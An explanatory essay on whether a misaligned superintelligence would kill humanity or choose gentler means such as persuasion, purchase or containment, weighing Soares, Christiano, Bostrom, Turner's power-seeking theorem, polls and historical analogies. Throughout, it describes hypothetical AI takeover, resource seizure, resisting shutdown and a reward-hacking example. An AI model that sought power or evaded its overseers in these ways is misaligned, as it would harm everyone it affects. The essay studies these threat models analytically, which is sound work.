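# Would a superintelligent AI choose violence over gentler ways of dealing with humanity?

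## What exactly is in dispute?

Researchers and writers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how a system far more capable than people would treat humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it would kill everyone. Others find that odd, because they think such a capable system should find a less brutal option that takes fewer resources, such as persuading people, paying them, isolating them or going elsewhere.

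People often argue about this in short exchanges online. In one discussion thread, a newcomer asked why some people feel so certain that a superintelligence would kill creators who pose no threat to it. One person pointed to what happened to Native Americans after Europeans arrived, but allowed that an AI might keep people as cheap, self-reproducing repair workers. Another reasoned that most goals have no use for humans, that humans would try to shut the machine down, and that it would therefore go to war with them and win. The second person went straight from humans being in the way to all humans being dead, and most of the dispute is about whether the first would lead to the second.

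### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including strategy and research. A good chess program is already that much better than any human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would also be that much better than diplomats, engineers and generals at their work.

An AI is misaligned when its goals go seriously against what its developers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of the case for catastrophe, points out that on looser definitions a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. He also retells a better example, in which an artificial agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Misalignment doesn't require malice,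 and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the idea that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous as a common misconception. Similarly, Holden Karnofsky explains in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, that he means an AI "aims" at something only in the sense that the chess computer Deep Blue "aimed" at checkmate, by choosing the moves most likely to lead there.

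AI takeover means misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power over the world without human consent, with or without violence. Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Humanity would then be like a family whose bookkeeper has, over some years, become the only person able to sign for its accounts. The family is physically unharmed but can't spend its own money without the bookkeeper.

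Indifference means giving no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. Most people are indifferent to plankton in the same way. This example comes from *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that makes the case for gentler outcomes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with human-like breadth.) The essay counts indifference among the good outcomes because humans mostly leave plankton alone. Soares, however, thinks indifference is what would kill humans. The essay partly concedes his point, noting that humans have been just as indifferent to many rainforest species and have badly harmed them.

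*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Someone good with numbers can become a tax inspector or a tax cheat, and a superintelligence could in principle devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis doesn't establish which goals an actual AI is likely to have, so it can't show by itself that a superintelligence would be dangerous. But it is a reason not to assume that enough intelligence brings kindness.

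Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and self-preservation, are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom gives the example of people who have nothing else in common but all file their tax returns, because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything they want. Thorstad argues that although money is useful to him, it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that most intelligent agents would pursue it, and both from the claim that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the third claim, which evidence for the first two does not establish.

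### Four claims in one sentence

"The AI will kill us" can mean any of the following:

- An AI would seize power.
- It would kill people because their deaths helped it to gain or keep power (killing as a means).
- People would die from whatever it did next, such as industrial growth that ruined their habitat (death as a by-product).
- Nobody would survive.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. An AI that used bribes and forged orders to take control of the world's data centres, payment systems and drone fleets would have seized power without killing anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes takeover in a way that fits this case: AI systems prefer to be in full control and so "wholly disempower" the humans trying to control them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay, considers a future in which people survive, and perhaps live very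 well, within whatever resources a superintelligence allots them.

Suppose a weaker AI, which armies could still threaten, destroys a city to make governments back down. Afterwards it builds its factories in orbit and leaves the air and the farmland alone. It has killed people as a means to an end, but nobody dies as a by-product. Or suppose an AI takes over without bloodshed, then industrialises so fast that the climate fails and most people starve, while a few million live on in shelters. Those deaths are a by-product, and humanity survives.

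The claims can come apart in the other direction as well. A failed grab for power could kill millions and leave humans in charge.

Some writers distinguish between these outcomes, and others don't. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lists loss of control, the disenfranchisement of all humans and extinction as separate ways a takeover could be catastrophic. By contrast, *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, found 14 instances, from 12 speakers, of an argument that starts with misaligned goals and ends with AI displacing humanity, "causing extinction or catastrophic harm". A listener who cares mainly about whether their children will be alive needs to know which of the two the speaker means.

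### The gentler options

A gentler option is any way for an AI to get what it wants from humans, or despite them, without killing them. Seven such options come up in these debates, and each would require something different from the AI.

- Persuasion: it would have to understand people well enough to win over those who control chips, power stations and armies, and to keep them won over.
- Purchase: it would need money, something people want to buy, and prices below what it would cost simply to take the goods.
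- Bargaining: it would need leverage, perhaps from breaking into critical systems or stealing secrets, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests, and a way round the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it later.
- Containment: it would have to watch people closely enough, and for long enough, that they could never build a rival or sabotage its work.
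- Care in captivity: it would need some reason to want living humans about, and an idea of their welfare that humans would recognise.
- Departure into space: it would need an industry that no longer depended on Earth, and a reason not to use Earth as well.
- Preservation as digital minds: it would need the technology to record human brains in enough detail to store or run them.

The last of these is hard to fit within the definition. In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares grants that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners, but he sees no plausible future for humanity that avoids something he would call death. Captivity raises a similar worry. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if an AI did find something like humans the most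 fascinating thing possible, the result would probably be horrible.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another part of the supplement, gives a general reply to such hopes. It argues that whatever an AI wants done, there will nearly always be a more efficient way to do it than keeping humans alive and thriving, and that people tend to start from a pleasant outcome and then invent reasons for an AI to want it. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects an AI to keep humans on as workers, customers or advisers, since a superintelligence could presumably build better ones. It is much weaker against containment or departure, which don't require humans to be useful. Those options depend on how much of a burden it would be for the AI to tolerate humans.

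### The standard argument

Arguments that AI is a threat differ in what they try to establish. One influential argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six premises in Thorstad's summary: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some misaligned agents will seek power over humans; this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity; and that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. None of these premises is about death, so the argument can succeed even if every human lives to old age. Showing that an AI would prefer gentler methods therefore does not weaken it.

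The standard argument, the one that Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom and others have made, goes further and ends in extinction. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Somebody will build a superintelligence.
2. With anything like present methods, it will be misaligned.
3. Power over the world will help it towards its goals, whatever they are, so it will seek that power.
4. It will succeed.
5. Once it can do as it likes, it will have reasons to act in ways that kill everyone, and no sufficient reason to hold back.

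The conclusion is that everyone dies. "Smart systems find gentler options" is an objection to premise 5. Someone can accept the other four premises and expect humans to lose control of their future permanently, but still reject premise 5.

Some presentations offer surprisingly little defence of this important premise. *IABIED Book Review*, a long and careful review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, breaks their thesis into four claims, the last of which includes the statement that a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction. The reviewer takes that claim as given, having seen no high-quality counterarguments to it, and spends the review on whether alignment is hard. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a weaker claim than "everyone dies". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he notes that human bodies consist of useful resources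 and that people depend on many more, and infers that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

Soares explicitly divides the premise into two claims. In his post, he argues only that a truly indifferent superintelligence would destroy humanity, partly for resources and partly because people left to themselves might build a rival. He says it is a further claim that the AI would in fact be indifferent, and he does not try to establish it there. Critics can therefore dispute either claim.

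### Cost, motive and ability

The objection comes in three forms, and an answer to one often leaves the others untouched.

Sometimes the dispute is over how difficult or risky violence would be for the AI. The pseudonymous blogger apxhard, in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, argues that the safest way for an AI to grow is to avoid large shocks to the system that supplies it with power, water and chips. Humans are unpredictable, which gives an AI a reason to get rid of them but also a reason not to provoke them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* adds that a more capable AI could eliminate humans more easily but could also avoid them more easily, so capability alone cannot settle which it would choose. That seems right, but it gives no more reason to expect gentleness than slaughter. A reply to the objection that violence is too difficult or risky has to compare it with the alternatives,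 as Soares does when he argues that taking people apart would be easier than guarding against whatever they might build next.

The objection can also concern motive. In this version, killing people may well take fewer resources than sparing them, but the AI cares about them slightly, enough to spend a tiny share of its resources, around a billionth or less, on their survival. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, from a podcast session, Yudkowsky accepts that so small a share would be enough. But he denies that slight caring would be any easier to produce than full caring, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment under Soares's post, thinks there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it. He adds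 that when sparing people takes so few resources, even a faint preference for or against their survival would outweigh the resources gained by killing them. A forum post of September 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, reviews the exchange and finds part of it unresolved.

Finally, the objection can be that a system clever enough to beat all of humanity is surely clever enough to get its way without killing anyone. The reply is that killing takes less skill than control. In *Comments on Can a Paperclip Maximizer*, the essayist Hanania recounts that he had imagined an AI taking over the world through ordinary politics, which would require it to predict how millions of people interact. His readers answered that an AI that wanted humans out of the way wouldn't need to do this. Hanania called these the most important comments he received and gave up the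 part of his argument that relied on the complexity of human societies. But how strong the reply is depends on how powerful the AI is when it acts. Christiano thinks that killing most humans might well be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while a very powerful one could make itself safe from humanity using a negligible share of its resources.

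## Why do people picture a violent AI?

Many people picture a violent AI without ever having weighed killing against the alternatives. In the online thread about why a superintelligence would kill harmless creators, the commenter who pointed to Native Americans first joked that it was for "the same reason that Hollywood thinks aliens will necessarily be hostile", and also mentioned the wild species that humans have wiped out. The newcomer who started the exchange had complained that people seemed to imagine a "brutal instinctual killer". Together they touched on the usual sources of the picture: stories, colonial conquest, the treatment of animals, and the habit of reading human motives into machines.

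### Rebellious machines in fiction

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers made in a factory revolt and kill all but one human. Film-makers kept the idea of machines revolting. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL turns on a spaceship's crew to save itself, and in *The Terminator*, the defence system Skynet starts a nuclear war.

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then stop needing one another. Only the fourth fear is of a violent machine. People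 hope AI will give them power over others, including through stronger weapons, but fear an "uprising" in which the machine turns on them.

It is harder to show that these stories shape what people believe. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots. The researchers worry that this image draws attention to "gun-toting killer robots" and away from problems such as biased algorithms. But only 14 people mentioned fiction, and only two of them named *The Terminator*. These answers give little support to the claim that Hollywood gave people the idea, although people can absorb a story without citing it.

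Cave and colleagues also asked about the fear of an uprising, using the statement "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of their respondents, 44% had heard of this idea, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited by it. Some 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. The statement doesn't mention violence, so someone who expected computers to run the world without hurting anybody could have called it likely.

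### What people tell pollsters

Two recent polls measured how many Americans think AI could cause human extinction, but not whether they pictured robot soldiers, an engineered virus or a human enemy with better weapons. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% counted AI among their top two issues. The difference between 16% and 27% doesn't show that fear rose, because choosing from a list of disasters is a different task from judging one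 alone.

People who work on AI can be just as vague. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for everything from bad actors with powerful AI to systems beyond human control. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so its results don't distinguish researchers who expect extinction from those who expect humanity to lose control. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question. The median answer was 10%, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Since language models learn from human writing, their agreement is probably better evidence of what people write about AI than of what AI will do.

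Some polls ask about particular harms, and most of the answers involve other people's use of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 77% worried about political chaos caused by US rivals, 71% about permanent job losses and 66% about AI replacing in-person relationships, according to GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* When YouGov interviewed people in the UK about AI, 32% raised misuse and online harms such as fraud and deepfakes. Many people may not be thinking of a superintelligence at all. In a US poll from October 2025, covered by Android Central (2025), 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

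Open-ended survey questions give a better idea of what people picture, because nobody supplies the options. In mid-2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of the 3,718 answers, about 11% concerned malicious use by people, 4% concerned alignment and control, and 3% concerned existential risk. One respondent wrote that they were worried about what people do with much stupider AI, not about a rogue superintelligence like HAL or Skynet. O’Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. But the figure doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, since someone who put the chance at one in ten could still have answered "jobs". Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, so their main worries may not be typical of AI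 researchers.

### The analogy with conquest

Colonial conquest is a more serious argument than a film because it happened. The commenter argued that natives have fared poorly when new arrivals were much more powerful. That is a fair generalisation, but "poorly" covers many different outcomes, and people died for different reasons in different places.

Disease caused most of the deaths when Europeans colonized the Americas. Smallpox, measles and influenza reached people who had no immunity, sometimes before any European did, and by the higher estimates the population fell by around 90% over a century or so. War, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse. An AI carries no germs, so the largest cause of those deaths has no counterpart in the AI case. An AI could get someone to make a pathogen, but it would first have to decide to kill people. The analogy is supposed to give us a reason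 to expect that decision, so we can't assume it when drawing the comparison.

After the discovery of gold in California, miners and ranchers wanted the land where indigenous people lived, but had little use for the people themselves. The indigenous population fell from roughly 150,000 in the 1840s to about 30,000 in the early 1870s. Disease, starvation and state-paid militias each killed many of them. The desire for land carries over to an AI fairly well, because mines, power plants and data centres take up space and use water. But settlers needed the same farmland and rivers as the people they displaced, whereas an AI could get energy and minerals where nobody lives.

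Conquerors who wanted workers had some reason to keep people alive, though often a weak one. The silver mines of Potosí and the rubber trade in King Leopold's Congo killed enormous numbers of people. An early AI would also need workers, since humans build its chips and keep its power on, but that would protect people only until machines could do the job. When rulers want revenue and labour more than empty land, they can take power without exterminating the population, as the British did in India. Around 1900, about a thousand senior civil servants, backed by an army made up largely of Indians, governed nearly 300 million people there. Many millions died in famines that the government did too little to relieve. In the terms of this debate, those deaths were a by-product of the takeover, and India's people as a whole survived.

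Conquerors also killed for religion, race and revenge. In 1904, after the Herero rose against German rule in what is now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his soldiers to shoot any Herero man found within the colony's borders and to drive out the women and children. An AI needn't share any such ideology. But rulers who have put down one revolt also fear the next, and that fear doesn't depend on ideology. Soares appeals to a similar fear when he argues that people left to themselves might build a rival superintelligence.

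This history therefore supports the claim that a much weaker group is in danger when a newcomer wants what the group lives on, or thinks the group might become strong enough to fight back. It doesn't support the broader conclusion people usually draw, that every large gap in power ends in extermination. The worst death toll came mainly from diseases the newcomers carried, which have no counterpart in a machine.

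### The analogy with animals

The same commenter said that humans had obliterated 90% of all non-human life. That is far too high, since most living matter is plants and microbes, which humans have not wiped out. Freitas-Groff makes the comparison more carefully in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He treats the arrival of a much smarter species as a reference class, a group of past events whose frequencies give a starting estimate for a new one.

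He collects several measures of how often a newly capable species drives others extinct, including the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached their territory and the island bird extinctions caused by invasive mammals. He lowers some of them because humans are unusual among new arrivals. Scaled to fifty years, the estimates run from 0 to 67% of species. Two reasonable ways of averaging them give answers that differ more than tenfold. The weighted average is 6.69%, while the weighted geometric mean, which a few very high values affect much less, is 0.524%.

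Freitas-Groff then combines this with other reference classes, such as earlier inventions and defective products. Depending on how he combines them, the starting estimate for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the estimate for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control ranges from 5% to 60%. He calls the exercise rough, and it involves many judgement calls. He also notes that animals may die out for biological reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Still, the expected loss of control is well above the risk of extinction, which is consistent with humans having taken over far more animal habitat than they have emptied of life.

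Hunters wiped out some species on purpose or through greed, but a frog species that dies out today has usually lost its wetland to people who never thought about frogs. The analogy with animals therefore suggests that any deaths an AI caused would be a by-product of its other activities, not the result of deliberate violence. It gives little comfort to anyone who expects a gentle AI, either, because the birds humans keep in the greatest numbers are chickens, which are raised for meat and eggs.

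### Human motives in machines

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that fears of AI conquest confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He attributes the combination of the two in ambitious men to evolution, and sees no law that makes every intelligent system want to conquer. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he cites women as an example of intelligence that evolved without this desire.

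The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun offer a biological explanation in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They write that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws. It helped our primate ancestors win status and have offspring, so humans tend to link it with dominance. We might not make that link if we had descended from elephants. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, so dominance seems more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for them.

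Defenders of the standard argument agree with much of this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds that intelligence doesn't supply goals. They start to disagree at the phrase "whatever goals people set". In an interview for Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, Soares illustrates the problem with Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. The broom is following its instructions, not rebelling. Letting the cauldron overflow is a very good way to make sure that it is full and stays full, and nobody told the broom to keep the floor dry.

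Suppose the broom could plan ahead. It would foresee that Mickey would come after it with an axe and that it couldn't fill cauldrons once chopped up, so it would have a reason to get the axe out of his reach. A goal and some foresight would be enough, without any survival instinct. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it answers Zador and LeCun's claim that a system without evolved drives would have no reason to resist people. Soares also doubts that people can reliably choose an AI's goal. Natural selection consistently rewarded reproduction, yet the humans it produced invented birth control. Training that rewards good behaviour could similarly produce a system whose goals are only loosely connected to that behaviour.

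But the reply doesn't show that the AI would choose violence. A clever broom could instead hide the axe, lock the door or persuade Mickey to go to bed.

Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, makes a more sweeping objection. He thinks people who fear AI take vague notions about themselves, such as consciousness, intention and general intelligence, put "super" in front of them, and believe they have described something. He argues that seeing further ahead in Go is no evidence of superintelligence, since a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead. In his view, a special fear of AI would make sense only if there were something it is like to be the machine, as there is something it is like to be a bat, and if its experience went beyond ours.

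This is a good objection to talk of computers "waking up", but a much weaker one to the standard argument, which doesn't rely on machines having experiences. Soares describes a capable system as one that is very good at finding actions that bring about a certain outcome. A timetable can't reroute the bus when the road floods, whereas such a system could find a way round almost any obstacle, including those people put in front of it.

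### Mercy can be a projection too

Natural selection gave humans pity, guilt and a reluctance to kill, as well as a taste for power. If an AI has no ambition because it never evolved, then by the same reasoning it has no mercy, unless that came from somewhere else. Zador and LeCun's argument is therefore a reason to expect an AI with neither ambition nor mercy, which could well be indifferent to humans.

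People who expect kindness often skip this step. One commenter in another thread hoped that an advanced AI would have "some sort of general value for life" or would prefer less suffering. Someone else pointed out that reliably building that in would mean we had already solved most of the alignment problem. In the Nautilus interview, Soares calls it a bias to assume that an AI will just happen to be on our side, as a child of loving parents might be. As a boy, he made the opposite mistake. He assumed people were malicious when they did things he would have done only out of malice, and later realised that they were just different from him. A kind person who would spare everyone if they had unlimited power can likewise wrongly conclude that a superintelligence would do the same.

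Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they could pick up something like human ambition or human compassion without evolving either. Knowing that they didn't evolve isn't enough to tell which they have picked up, so researchers have to look at how they behave.

### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. For example, a disaster film is a bad reason to fear asteroids, but asteroids have hit the Earth. People who expect a violent AI only because of films should be less confident once they notice this, and so should people who are optimistic only because of friendly robots in films. This doesn't weaken arguments that never relied on films.

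Fiction can help people examine such arguments. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, a 2024 article, warns that apocalyptic stories may damage trust in useful AI, but adds that they open these scenarios to public reasoning. Readers can then dismiss unfounded fears and give a fair hearing to fears that sound far-fetched. When considering a violent AI, it helps to set aside what stories include for drama. Machines in films march on cities and leave a resistance alive because the plot needs a war that the heroes might win. In the standard argument, the AI leaves no survivors and doesn't need a war to do it. The best historical support for that argument is that the settlers wanted what other people were living on. Whether an AI would want the same things depends more on energy and materials than on psychology.

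## Does a need for resources give an AI a reason to kill?

A superintelligence might want energy and raw materials, much as the miners who came to California wanted land and water. Soares argues from that possibility in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which covers only an AI that is truly indifferent to people. He starts from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would neither hate nor love people but could find another use for their atoms.

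### Living things as fuel

Soares reasons that an AI could use the energy stored in plants and animals to think faster, develop technology sooner or send out space probes earlier. An early start would matter to a very ambitious AI because the universe is expanding, and some galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today will later be out of range.

He estimates that burning everything alive on a square metre of the Earth would release about ten times the energy that area receives from sunlight in a day. He gives this figure from memory and says he hasn't done the calculation for years, but a rough check supports it. Plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 900 billion tonnes of dry matter, nearly all of it on land. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, burning it would release 1.6 × 10²² joules, or about 110 megajoules per square metre of land. That is about seven times the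 energy a square metre receives from sunlight on an average day, which is about 16 megajoules.

The comparison overstates the value of living things as fuel, because an AI could burn them only once. When a commenter pointed this out, another replied that the AI might as well burn them and then put solar panels on top. In about five weeks, panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would produce as much energy as burning all the living things, so the ground is a far better source of energy for an AI than whatever grows on it. Eight billion human bodies, at about 500 megajoules each, would supply less than three days of humanity's present energy use. An AI that wanted energy would have much more reason to take people's land than their atoms, and people would die because they had nowhere to grow food.

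These small numbers don't refute Soares. For a truly indifferent AI, he argues, it matters only whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to get it out. Power stations that burn wood pellets show that even humans can come out ahead on trees. (Crematoria use more fuel than a body contains, so with present technology humans would make a loss on people.)

### The Sun and the asteroids

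An AI that needs resources might get them from space and leave people alone. In less than a ten-thousandth of a second, the Sun gives off as much energy as all the Earth's plants contain, and the uninhabited asteroids hold plenty of metal.

Soares answers that taking the Sun's energy would kill people too. An AI could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors all the way round the Sun, and the Earth would then freeze over. The solar system probably contains enough material for this, though one reader objected that it doesn't. Mercury alone, spread around the Sun at its present distance, would provide about eight kilograms for every square metre. It is less certain that the Earth would freeze, because the collectors would give off waste heat as infrared light and some of it would reach us. But crops can't grow by infrared light, so most people would starve anyway.

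His other answer is that the AI doesn't have to choose. Someone who sees a £50 note and a £5 note on the pavement doesn't leave the £5 behind because the £50 is worth more. In the same way, an AI could mine the asteroids and strip the Earth as well. This answer is right if the AI is completely indifferent to people and would gain more from stripping the Earth than it would use up in doing so. But an AI with even a faint wish to keep people alive could leave a gap in its solar collectors and lose almost nothing, because the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

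### Deaths from industrial growth

In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano says he thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a more important and more believable danger than the enclosing of the Sun. They would certainly come sooner, because an AI would need a large industry before it could take Mercury apart, and it would presumably build the first part of it on Earth.

Such growth could kill people through waste heat, without the AI or anyone else intending it. Nearly all the energy that factories and data centres use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so our waste heat makes little difference to the climate. But if machines powered by nuclear fusion started building more machines, and their energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would exceed 20,000 terawatts after ten years.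 The planet would then have to get rid of about a sixth more heat than it does now. That would warm it by around ten degrees Celsius, even without feedbacks such as melting ice, and harvests would fail well before it got that hot.

Other by-products could be just as deadly, such as poisoned rivers or farmland buried under factories. The goal behind the growth could even be kind. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) repeats an example of an AI that is given the task of curing cancer and covers the living world with robotic laboratories.

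An AI could avoid all this by building more slowly or by moving its industry into space. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by about a month. A single AI with no rivals would lose very little by waiting. But one of several AIs at war with each other might lose everything, because a few days' lead could decide who gets most of the resources. Human governments also accept long-term damage to gain an advantage in war. Britain cut down large areas of woodland during the First World War to prop up mines and trenches, though it knew the trees would take decades to replace.

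Christiano therefore thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. He considers it less likely that an AI would care nothing for people and kill them incidentally for their resources. He also mentions AIs with unusual preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, or being too impatient to accept any delay. Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could easily gain a decisive advantage. Both think an AI's need for resources could lead to everyone's death, but Christiano's version, unlike Soares's, doesn't require an AI that cares nothing for people, since one that cared a little might still feel forced to hurry.

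### Why almost any AI would want more

So far the argument has assumed that the AI wants more energy and materials than it already has. The case for this assumption goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built to play chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, all in order to play better chess. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

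In 2012, Bostrom turned Omohundro's claim into the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five aims that would help with most goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. At that stage, the case rested on reasoning about imaginary machines. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh classify Omohundro's claim as relying on philosophical arguments and expert judgement.

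Benson-Tilsen and Soares then put the idea into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score for the state of each one. The agent tries to make the total as high as possible:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose it is indifferent to region 3, where people live, and could build solar panels there that would return all the energy and materials it put in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", and they prove that adding one to the agent's plans for other regions never lowers its total score. Since the extra energy may raise its score elsewhere, the agent has a reason to build the panels and no reason not to. It will reliably leave region 3 alone only if region 3's score gives it a reason to. They conclude that such an agent would trade with people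 only while it gained more from trade than from force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their proofs are easy and will seem trivial to anyone who already agreed with Omohundro. But the model shows that the conclusion depends on the AI gaining more resources from a region than it uses to take them. The AI is the only agent in the model, so no one can decide to fight back. Resistance could appear only as an increase in the resources the AI needs to take a region, and if that increase were large enough, the AI would no longer gain by taking it.

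### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known mathematical result on instrumental convergence comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible. Power here roughly means the ability to achieve many different goals.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to one room, and the right branch leads to a hall with three rooms. Each room holds a randomly chosen reward. The largest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, so going right is the best plan for about three out of four random choices of reward. Now suppose the left branch leads to the robot's off switch and the right branch leads to a thousand possible futures. Staying switched on is then the best plan for about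 999 out of every 1,000 random choices of reward, even though nobody programmed the robot to want to survive.

Turner and colleagues prove a similar but much more general result. If an environment has certain symmetries, then for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the optimal policy keeps more options open. They count "most" by swapping rewards between outcomes and comparing how many of the resulting arrangements favour each choice.

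This is a real result, but it is far from a prediction that AIs will kill people. The robot in the corridor harms nobody by going right. An AI could also gain options without gaining power over others, for example by learning chemistry or saving money. Killing everyone would close off options, because it would irreversibly rule out every future with people in it. The theorem doesn't establish whether an AI that had counted its options would kill people who could switch it off or keep them alive in case it found a use for them later.

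The theorem also concerns perfect agents with randomly chosen rewards, whereas developers train imperfect systems towards goals they have picked. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, reports the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that we have no reason to expect factory-built cars to break down just because most ways of putting car parts together don't produce a working car. The worry about alignment is that developers can't yet choose an AI's goals as reliably as engineers assemble cars, and Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether they can. Turner himself has warned against treating a theorem about optimal policies as a forecast about trained systems. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many imperfect decision-makers, which partly removes the limitation to perfect agents, but the extended theorem still doesn't address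 violence.

### The philosophers' objections

J. Dmitri Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also starts with an agent whose desires are random, but reaches a much less alarming conclusion. Gallow finds that rationality would make such an agent somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to choose acts that give it more choices later. He finds no similar tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. He concludes that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

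If an AI's desires were so random that it might want any arrangement of the world as much as any other, we would have no reason to expect it to seek resources. It would be just as likely to want a world in which it owns nothing as one in which it owns everything. A defender of Bostrom can reply that nobody would build an AI like that. Companies want systems that make more money, cure more patients or prove more theorems, and additional computers and electricity would help with all of these. This is a good reply, but it relies on knowing something about the AI's goals, and part of the appeal of instrumental convergence was that we didn't need to know anything about them.

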